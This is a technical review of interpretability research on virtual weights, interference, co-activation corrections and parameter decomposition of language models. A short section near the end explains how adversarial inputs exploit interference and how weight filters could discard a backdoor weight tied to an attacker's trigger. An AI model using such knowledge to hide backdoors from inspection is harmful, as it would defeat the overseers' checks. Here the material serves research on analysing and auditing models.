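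### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer stores three features in two dimensions and the next layer has to recover all three. One good arrangement represents the features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The virtual weight from each feature to its own output is then 1, and the virtual weight from each feature to another's output is cos 120° = −1/2. The ideal table of virtual weights would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, but that table has rank 3, and a table that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2 (all its rows are combinations of two rows).

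The table shows the results when each active feature has the value 1 and a ReLU without a bias produces the outputs.

| Active features | Before the ReLU | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the negative weights push the other two values below zero, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the network recovers the active feature perfectly. When two are active, each halves the other's output. When all three are active, they cancel completely.

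The effect of the weight from feature 1 to feature 2 therefore depends on how often the two features occur together. Let q be the proportion of inputs on which both are active, and suppose all three features are never active together. Without this weight, the second output would be 1 instead of 1/2 on those inputs, so the average squared error would fall by q/4. If q is 0, the weight has no effect. The weight is −1/2 whatever the value of q, and q cannot be calculated from the three directions.

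The same thing happens when the second layer does more than copy. Olah described the general case in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) and called it weight superposition. In this account, there is an ideal weight between each feature in one layer and each feature in the next. If both layers have fewer dimensions than features, each ideal weight also contributes to the virtual weights between other pairs of features, in proportion to the overlap at one end times the overlap at the other. For example, if the ideal weight from A to B is 4, C overlaps with A by −1/2, and D overlaps with B by −1/2, this adds 4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = 1 to the virtual weight from C to D, even if C and D are unrelated.

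This calculation assumes that the contributions of all the ideal weights add up, which Olah and colleagues later came to doubt. Suppose two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, since a ReLU can separate the features afterwards. Adding the two contributions would give 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, twice the weight needed. If such sharing is common, standard techniques for undoing a linear compression can't recover the ideal weights. Parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, makes a similar assumption, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested it on a network where the interference is known.

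### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues studied the problem in small networks where they knew the right answer. They trained a network to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, so any two were active together on about one in 2,500 inputs. The 2,000 numbers in the trained matrix produce 10,000 virtual weights, but the task requires only the 100 that connect each feature to itself.

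Interference in virtual weights can be defined in two ways. The first compares each virtual weight with its ideal value and calls the difference interference. Finding the ideal values in a real network would require training a separate weight for each pair of features. The second definition removes one virtual weight at a time and classes it as an interference weight if the loss falls or stays the same.

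In the example with three features, the ideal weight between two different features is 0 if the two sometimes occur together without the third. The interference under the first definition is therefore −1/2, however rare the pair is. Under the second definition, the harm is q/4, which shrinks as the pair becomes rarer. If the two features never occur together, the first definition doesn't determine a unique ideal weight, because every weight of 0 or less gives the same outputs. Choosing 0 requires an added preference for small weights. Both definitions therefore depend on the data, although the virtual weights don't.

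Training a second network from a different random start is another way to tell useful weights from interference weights. When Olah and colleagues plotted the virtual weights of two such networks against each other, the 100 useful weights were clearly positive in both, and the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the networks. This test doesn't require examining activations, but training the second network requires the original training data, or at least similar data.

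In the copying network, keeping the large weights and ignoring the small ones would almost work. This approach works less well in real networks. An earlier study of a one-layer language model had found a feature for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) whose useful and apparently accidental weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a network that had to perform a random computation on 128 features in 16 dimensions instead of copying them.

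Another of their experiments used two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two features from one set and none from the other, so features from different sets never occurred together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. The three-feature example suggests that this happens because, after a ReLU, a negative weight between features that never occur together does not increase the loss, so training does little to keep it small. A reader who started with the largest weights could easily start with connections that never affect an output. Olah and colleagues present all these results as preliminary, like experiments one might show at a lab meeting.

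### Correcting weights with co-activation

Measuring either kind of interference directly is impractical in a large model. Ten million features form a hundred trillion pairs, and each pair would need its own trained weight or its own test of the loss. Researchers therefore use statistics that are easier to compute, most of which depend on how often two features are active together.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used two such corrections. They fitted transcoders whose features read from one layer and can write to all the later ones. The virtual weight V from a source feature to a target feature is the inner product of what the source writes, summed over the layers in between, and the direction that the target reads. If a_s and a_t are the two activations and E is the average over the data, the corrected weights are

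ERA = V × E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)]

TWERA = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t].

The expression 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA, short for expected residual attribution, is the average direct contribution of the source to the target, counting only inputs on which the target is active. ERA comes from earlier work on transcoders by Dunefsky and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues added TWERA, a target-weighted version that gives more weight to inputs on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations often mix unrelated meanings. TWERA also divides by the target's average activation, so a target doesn't score low just because it is rarely active.

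Suppose a feature has a virtual weight of 5 to target A and 0.5 to target B. The feature is never active together with A. It is active together with B on 1% of inputs, where both have the value 1, and B is inactive on all other inputs. The connection to A then has an ERA and a TWERA of 0. The connection to B has an ERA of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and a TWERA of 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.5. Both measures rank the connection to B higher, although its weight is smaller.

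Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that makes a small 18-layer language model produce the name of a game. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. When they sorted the connections by TWERA instead, many more of the top ones made sense. A similar game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated concepts disappeared.

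They then sampled 1,000 features from the same model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove interference, because the sample could have missed text where these connections matter.

Both corrections can miss inhibition. If a weight of −10 switches off its target every time the source is active, the two features are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both 0, even though the weight may be the only reason the target stays off. TWERA also moves many connections with tiny virtual weights up the list, so it does more than remove large accidental weights. *Circuit Insights* argues that the scores are of limited use as a purely weight-based method because they depend on the dataset and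 can differ greatly from the original weights.

Another approach is to restrict the inputs and leave the weights as they are. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. The uncorrected virtual weights between these features mostly made sense. Some features that detect a particular number in the sum feed features that act like entries in an addition table. For example, the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 promotes answers ending in 5. The researchers could read this structure directly from the weights, but only after the choice of sums had removed nearly all the other features.

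Olah and colleagues tested four easily computed measures on their harder toy network: the size of a virtual weight, its average effect, its target-weighted effect, and how often the two features it connects are active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The measures looked much more promising when scored by how much of the total benefit to the loss they captured than by how many of the real weights they found.

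Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this network in *Matryoshka Attribution*, but kept its first matrix fixed during training. They trained a ranking of all the weights, rather than computing a statistic for each one, so that keeping only the top weights would give a low loss, however many were kept. This ranking did far better than all four measures, and at some sizes the reduced network had a lower loss than the full one, as one would expect if some of the removed weights were harmful. But the ranking was trained on the network's task, so it depends on data even more directly than co-activation does.

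### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained language model small enough for direct measurement. The model has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on English text and code, then fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP layer.

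Elhage and colleagues had multiplied out the matrices of a one-layer model without an MLP. Here the same procedure gives direct weights from tokens to output scores, from tokens to features, and from features to output scores. Each head adds three more tables, one for where it attends and two for how the attended tokens affect the features and the scores. The tables include positions in the text as additional inputs. They contain about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, they reproduce the original model's outputs exactly.

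In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts the final "E" after the token "IN". Of the three paths to the output, the direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths also give it a fairly high score.

The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight connects two tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain it. To find out whether such weights have any effect, Turner and colleagues measured two quantities they call effectiveness and helpfulness.

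Effectiveness estimates how far the model's predicted probabilities would move if one removed the weight. For a weight w leading directly to a token's score, it is

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. A large weight can have almost no effect if other paths already make the token very unlikely. Suppose the source is active with s = 1. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 contributes about 0.00008, and a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.125, over 1,500 times as much. For weights that lead to features or affect attention, Turner and colleagues work out the resulting changes in the scores and apply the same idea.

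Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight. For a weight leading directly to a token's score, it equals

E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(the token comes next)].

The first term is negative whenever a positive weight is in use, because raising one token's score takes probability away from all the others. The second term is the benefit when that token comes next. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the second term is always 0 for this weight, so the weight must be harmful on that data. Showing this takes only one fact about the text, but the weights don't contain that fact. The harm is small. With a weight of 4 and a probability of 0.00001, it would be about 0.00001 nats for each "IN" (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

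Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight on about 537 million tokens. Computing helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that don't lead directly to the output, so they measured it for random samples, using a billion tokens. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding out which effect is larger takes a lot of text.

The "utions" weight was roughly a thousandth as effective as the strongest weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible continuations in capital letters. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights led to Arabic script, and these also dropped down the list. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were already helpful, and sorting changed little. So you can't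 tell from size alone whether a large virtual weight is important.

Another feature responds to line breaks inside repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. But the attention path also carries information about position, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the sum of the two is nearly constant. The most effective direct weights include negative ones from spaces and other white space. These tokens receive about as much input through attention as line breaks do, and the negative weights keep the feature off when they appear. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would probably have missed the inhibitory mechanism that these measurements point to.

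Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each kind of table, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed together, so no cutoff separates them cleanly. This is a reasonable result of training, which corrects a weight that causes large errors much more strongly than one that hardly affects the output.

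Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats, while the full model's predictions are about 4.9 nats better than uniform guessing. Removing 85% raised the loss by about 0.07 nats. Performance was much worse when only 1% remained, which is roughly as many weights as the original model had parameters. Choosing which weights to remove by size worked far less well than choosing by effectiveness.

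This leaves many weights to read. Of 7,765 weights chosen at random, 47.6% were helpful on average. Even after allowing for sampling error, tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model are clearly helpful. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. But even the 2.4% would contain about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They also point out that removing many weights at once may have effects that measurements of single weights don't predict.

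Turner and colleagues suspect that the main reason for this is the choice of basis, and that a better way of scoring individual weights would not help much. The same computation can require many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one, and the model has learned that the second kind often follows the first. This rule takes a million weights when written as connections between tokens, all of which may be helpful, but only one when written as a connection between the two categories. They also mention that several of their transcoder features, and probably the attention heads, still mix different functions.

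They haven't found a basis that makes the model simple, so this remains a hypothesis. Part of the explanation may be that text contains very many separate regularities, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect. For example, "T" and "E" often follow "IN" in capitals, which is partly a fact about English words, and no change of basis turns every such fact into a general rule. The experiment does show that interference is only part of the difficulty, since removing the weights that do nothing still leaves too many useful ones to read individually.

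### Correlated features

Overlap between two features can help if they usually occur together, whereas in the cases so far it was useless or harmful. Suppose two features are always active together with the value 1, and both are represented in a single dimension by the same vector, of length 1/√2. All four virtual weights are then 1/2. Each output receives 1/2 from its own feature and 1/2 from the other, so both are exactly 1. Removing the weight from one feature to the other would wrongly halve one output. If only one feature is active, both outputs are 1/2, which is wrong for both. Whether this weight is useful therefore depends, again, on the data.

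In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied such cases with real text. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia articles, and trained networks to compress and recover these lists. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and when both are present, the overlap between their directions helps the network recover "Christmas". But if all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

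The word "Beatles" shows how much a network can rely on such overlaps. If "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network hardly recovers it. It does much better in real text, scoring above 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Of the text chunks containing the word, 81% gave a better reconstruction than the word alone. Related words, such as the surnames of the band's members, supply the missing signal. A negative bias and the ReLU prevent the network from outputting "Beatles" every time these words appear without it.

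Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. These weights also arise because features share dimensions, but they lower the loss, so they aren't interference weights by Turner and colleagues' definition. Constructive interference was more common when the network had few dimensions or when training included weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the example with two features that always occur together, the squared lengths of the directions add up to 1, but storing the features separately would require a total of 2.

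The same process can produce recognisable shapes. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, so the directions for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. Given enough dimensions, the network stores the months separately and the circle disappears, even though the correlations in the text are unchanged. The geometry of features therefore depends on both the correlations in the data and the number of dimensions in the network.

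A similar shape can arise without any correlations. Networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face also arrange them in a circle, because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, but the network's representations still contained a map. A linear formula fitted to the representations of some cities could predict the coordinates of others very accurately. A circle or a map in the weights is therefore not enough to show that neighbouring features occur together. To find out why the shape arose, one needs either the co-occurrence statistics or an explanation of how the network uses the coordinates.

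Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine geometry and statistics in a single measure for the features of sparse autoencoders. Their effective interference between two features is

overlap of the directions × frequency of co-activation × average product of the activations when both are active.

If two features have an overlap of −1/2 and are both active, each with value 1, on 1% of inputs, their effective interference is −0.005. If they are never active together, it is 0, however much their directions overlap. Considering overlap and co-activation separately also distinguishes frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones, which can have the same average interference.

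They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. During training, the total overlap between directions rose, while effective interference rose at first and then fell. Training had mainly separated the directions of features that were active together. Someone who looked only at the directions would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

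A positive value of the measure means that two features make the reconstructed vector longer when they are active together, and a negative value means that they partly cancel. Costa and Tolooshams stress that the sign does not show whether the reconstruction becomes more accurate or how the interaction affects the language model. The measure also depends on which features the autoencoder learned, and a different autoencoder may divide the same activations differently.

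### Inputs that ordinary data doesn't contain

All these corrections can discard weights that are a real part of the network's function. The −1/2 weights in the first example have no effect as long as features 1, 2 and 3 never occur together. But an input that activates all three makes every output 0, so someone could hide feature 1 from the next layer just by adding features 2 and 3. The uncorrected weights show this immediately, although ordinary data would not reveal it.

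*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* describes the same possibility in larger networks. Most features are inactive on natural inputs, which keeps interference manageable, but an attacker can construct inputs that activate combinations of features never found in natural data. A filter based on effectiveness would probably also have removed many of the edge-pixel weights that Pearce and colleagues used to attack their digit classifier, because those weights contribute little on ordinary images.

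Olah and colleagues accept that interference weights describe real connections, and they mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples. They still think researchers can probably mostly ignore them when studying alignment, roughly the question of whether a model has the goals its developers intended. But they aren't fully convinced of this view and write that it "warrants serious scrutiny." They think the answer may determine whether researchers can analyze a whole model through its weights at all.

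Ignoring interference weights is easiest to justify when studying what a network has learned to do on data like its training data, because they add little to that behaviour and removing them makes the rest easier to see. It is much harder to justify for questions about every possible input, or about inputs chosen to cause a failure. A change in the data can also make a helpful weight harmful. Prieto and colleagues note that constructive interference lines up less well with the signal when the correlations in new data differ from those in training.

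A filter that relies on co-activation, effectiveness or helpfulness could also discard a weight that implements a backdoor. Suppose a network has a feature that detects an attacker's trigger, and a large weight connects that feature to a harmful output. In a sample without the trigger, the feature is never active, so all three scores are exactly 0, and the filter would discard the weight together with the unused interference weights.

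## What counts as a mechanism

Virtual weights connect units that researchers have already chosen. Turner and colleagues suspected that their choice of units was the main reason so many useful connections remained. Several groups have therefore tried to get the units from the weights.

Layers, attention heads and neurons are parts that the architecture defines without any data. But one neuron can contribute to several unrelated computations, and a computation can be spread across many neurons or heads. Researchers disagree about how serious a problem this is. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparsity, though, means that few units are used on a typical input, so it also depends on the inputs.

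A mechanism, loosely, is a part of the network that does one job. Finding mechanisms in a weight matrix requires splitting the matrix into parts, and the weights don't determine how to split it. Take a layer that copies x1 to its first output and x2 to its second. We can split it into a part that copies x1 and a part that copies x2. We can also split it into a part that writes the average, (x1 + x2)/2, to both outputs and a part that adds (x1 − x2)/2 to the first output and subtracts it from the second. In both splits, the parts add up to the same matrix. The table shows how many parts of each split produce a nonzero output on each of four inputs.

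| Input | Split by coordinate | Split by average and difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

Methods that split a network's weights into parts all use some version of the rule that a good split uses few parts at a time. Which split is better by this rule depends on which inputs occur.

### Components that sum to the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and write it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called components. A component can include weights from several layers. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, they expect a single component to hold that fact, even if the fact involves neurons scattered across the network. Removing the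 component should change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

They ask for three properties. The components must add up to the original weights. As few of them as possible should be needed to replicate the network's behaviour "on its training distribution". Each should also be simple, meaning it involves few directions and few layers. Both splits of the copying layer add up to the weights and have equally simple parts, so we can choose between them only by the second property, which depends on the training distribution.

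To find the components, APD runs an input through the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds up the components with the largest estimates, runs the input again using only their sum, and adjusts the components to make the two outputs more similar. Braun and colleagues tested this on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms they knew, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons, and recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

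Each component in APD takes as much memory as the whole network. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each matrix into pieces that take much less memory. SPD also replaces APD's gradient estimates with a second network that predicts which pieces can be removed on a given input, and it checks these predictions by removing pieces at random.

### Removing parts in any combination

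Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended SPD to a complete language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts U Vᵀ and a remainder. A part reads one direction, V, from the incoming vector and writes one direction, U. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.
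2. For every part and every position in a text, a second network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 from the activations of the original model. A value of 1 means that removing the part would change the output. A value of 0 means that one can remove it, wholly or partly, without consequences.
3. It multiplies each part by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, and a part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
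4. It compares the output of the altered model with the original output, once with random values of r and once with values that an optimizer has chosen to make the difference as large as possible.
5. It adjusts the parts and the second network to reduce a weighted sum of five losses.

Two of the losses are the output differences under random and adversarial ablation. Another penalizes large remainders. A fourth adds up the causal importances, each raised to a power, so that few parts count as important on each input. The last penalizes parts that are important very often. If a part has importance 1 at s positions in a batch of text and 0 elsewhere, this penalty is proportional to s log2(1 + s). That value is 9.3 for one part that is important at four positions, but totals 6.3 for two parts that are each important at two positions. The penalty therefore favors splitting a part that does two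 unrelated jobs, but it also makes the definition of a part depend directly on how often each job occurs in the data.

VPD tests so many combinations because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises a token's score by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes all the unimportant parts together could classify both as unimportant. Removing just one changes the score, so VPD has to treat both as important.

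The requirement also rules out explanations that merely record the data. One could invent a separate component for each training example that gives the right output on that example, and call it unimportant on all the others. A final component would correct the sum. This would reproduce the network's outputs on every training example without describing anything inside the network. The scheme fails if the supposedly unimportant components may stay switched on, because they then interfere with one another.

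Giving the adversary complete freedom would make the test too strict. Suppose 100 unused parts contribute a little noise, half adding 0.01 to a score and half subtracting 0.01. The noise sums to zero, but an adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises the score by 0.5. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts, to catch faults that affect many inputs and ignore accidents on a single one. This restriction is sensible for most purposes, but it makes the result depend on the data again, since a fault that matters on only one rare input will hardly affect it.

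### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a large public collection of text. They left out the embedding and unembedding and split the other 24 matrices into parts. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use, and on average 205 were important at any one position.

The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With all the parts at full strength and no remainder, the loss was 2.72. It rose to 2.84 under random ablation and to 2.94 when only parts with nonzero importance remained. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the parts that VPD marks as important leave out much of what the model learned later.

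Adversarial ablation did more damage. After 20 steps of optimization, the adversary's choices produced predictions with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original (identical predictions would score 0). After 160 steps the divergence was 25, far worse than uniform guessing, which would score roughly 8. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable and don't know how much is enough, but they expect that a better method could achieve much more than this.

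The adversarial test showed that parts which can produce an answer on their own may not explain how the model arrives at it. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A search for a small set of parts that would preserve this prediction with everything else removed found six. They form two plausible pathways, one that carries femaleness forward from "princess" and one that recognises a verb likely to precede a pronoun. On their own they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does. But when an adversary chose which of the other parts to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and even then the probability fell to 0.443 in the worst case found. The six parts are not a full explanation because they leave out how the model counteracts the many other parts that push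 towards different words.

### Static interaction strength

Parts also have to be related to one another, and here Bushnaq and colleagues offer a measure that is meant to need only weights. An attention head's score for two positions is a sum over pairs of parts, one from the query matrix (labelled c) and one from the key matrix (labelled k). Each pair contributes

(x·V_c) × (U_c · R U_k) × (V_k·y),

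where x is the vector at the attending position and y is the vector at the attended one. R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. Bushnaq and colleagues call this product the data-dependent interaction strength. Its middle factor contains no activations, so it looks like a property of the weights.

On its own, though, the middle factor has no definite size or sign. Doubling V and halving U leaves a part unchanged but halves the factor. Multiplying V by its length and dividing it out again would achieve nothing, so the researchers instead scale each U by the length of its V, which makes the result independent of such choices. Reversing the signs of both U and V also leaves a part unchanged, but it reverses the sign of the factor, and nothing in the weights says which version to use. The static interaction strength is therefore

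s_c s_k |V_c| |V_k| (U_c · R U_k),

where s_c is the sign of the average of x·V_c over the tokens on which the part is causally important, and s_k is the corresponding sign for the key part. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they "cheat slightly" by importing this statistic from data. They then rescale the results within each head so that they can compare heads.

The sign of the pair's effect on the attention score depends on the vectors that reach the head. Suppose V_c and V_k have length 1 and the middle factor is 6. If incoming vectors typically have a component of 1 along both directions, the pair raises the score by 6. If the component along V_c is typically −1 instead, the pair lowers the score by 6. The parts and the predictions of their importance also come from running text through the model, so the measure is "static" only in the sense that it doesn't change from one text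 to the next.

Static strength is still useful. In the model's second attention layer, one query part and one key part are important on nearly every token. In several heads, the pair's static strength is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, which suggests that the pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part did sharply reduce attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query parts made no visible difference.

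Static strength is less informative for parts that are seldom important. For example, another query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and interacts strongly with a key part that responds to "it". The pair contributes to attention only when a text contains both such a verb and "it", and the verb-detecting part is usually unimportant in phrases such as "he was". The static strength identifies which two words can interact, but finding out how often they do requires examining text.

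Bushnaq and colleagues also compare what different heads read and write, and weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose one head reads the direction (1, 1) and another reads (1, −1). These are perpendicular, so their unweighted similarity, measured as a squared cosine, is 0. If the activations vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, the weighted directions are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the similarity is (99/101)², or about 0.96. On such data the heads receive nearly the same information, even though they read perpendicular directions. The weighted similarity is the right measure of whether heads duplicate one another's work in practice, but it can't be computed from the weights alone.

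### Larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone don't specify which parts the model uses, and that this is closely related to the difficulty of applying VPD to large models. Their alternative jointly finds features in the activations and parts in the weights. Each part is switched on exactly when its feature is active. The parts must reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas VPD uses the output of the whole model, many layers later.

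One matrix in each of three models was split into parts, and a language model judged the results. The judge saw four text examples that activate a part and one that belongs to a different part, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.20.

| Model | VPD | VPD with the added local loss | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
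| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

In Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts most closely tied to a chosen feature affected that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random parts. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, which is no better than removing random parts.

VPD did poorly here, but the results come from a rival group's runs, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several of VPD's settings need extensive tuning for each new model. The two methods also offer different guarantees. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the weights and that unused parts can be removed in any combination, after finding that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. They point out that even a transcoder counts as parameter decomposition under their definition. Their parts are easier to interpret in large models partly because they are tied more closely to activations,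 so they also depend on data, as sparse autoencoders do.

### Networks with few connections

Another way to get readable parts is to train a network in which almost all the weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, though training takes a great deal of compute.

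To find the circuit behind a skill, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still performs it, and fixed everything else at its average activation over the training data. The definition of a circuit therefore depends on both the task examples, which determine what to keep, and the general training text, which sets the values that replace everything else. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model.

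The circuit for closing strings is simple enough to describe in full. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that one could have understood the circuit without task data. But they used task data to identify the nine, and the other 32 presumably serve other inputs.

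Leo Gao (2025), in a post of the same title, calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent", meaning that one set of connections covers every example of a task. The best evidence that they capture more than the examples used to find them comes from a circuit for closing nested lists. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues found the circuit using one set of inputs and realised that longer lists would dilute this average. For example, two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05. The complete model failed on longer lists, as they had predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

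Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, shows that such success isn't guaranteed. He trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that performs an absurd task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", where the sensible continuations were "he" and "she". The search found one with about 30 nodes and an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task. Since the search can find a circuit for a skill the model doesn't have, it may also misdescribe the skills the model does have.

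In another test, prompts mentioned two people of opposite sex, and the model had to choose the pronoun for the first. A circuit can succeed by using the first person's sex or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first strategy works when both people have the same sex. The model chose the right pronoun on 81% of such prompts, but many of the circuits the search found in it were almost always wrong on them. The search had selected the circuits' parts using data on which the two strategies agree. That data can't distinguish the strategies, just as data with equal bits can't distinguish ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) from ReLU(x1).

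Drori says his results are evidence against the search, not against sparse training. He replaced removed nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than the averages Gao and colleagues used. In hindsight, he thinks averages might have been more faithful. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition commented on his post, recommending random or adversarial ablation instead, because a search that removes a fixed set of nodes can choose ones whose effects happen to cancel. The six parts in the princess example had the same problem.

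### When a single weight matters

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests each weight on general text, rather than on a chosen task, to find the inputs where removing the weight changes the model's predictions. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules based on the places where the change is largest, written as Python functions of the nearby tokens. For instance, one weight matters on the keywords "import" and "from".

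*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* scores each rule using two measurements. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else reduces the increase to 0.0008, that recovers 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The second condition is needed because a rule that applied everywhere would score 1 without explaining anything.

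The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten more text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

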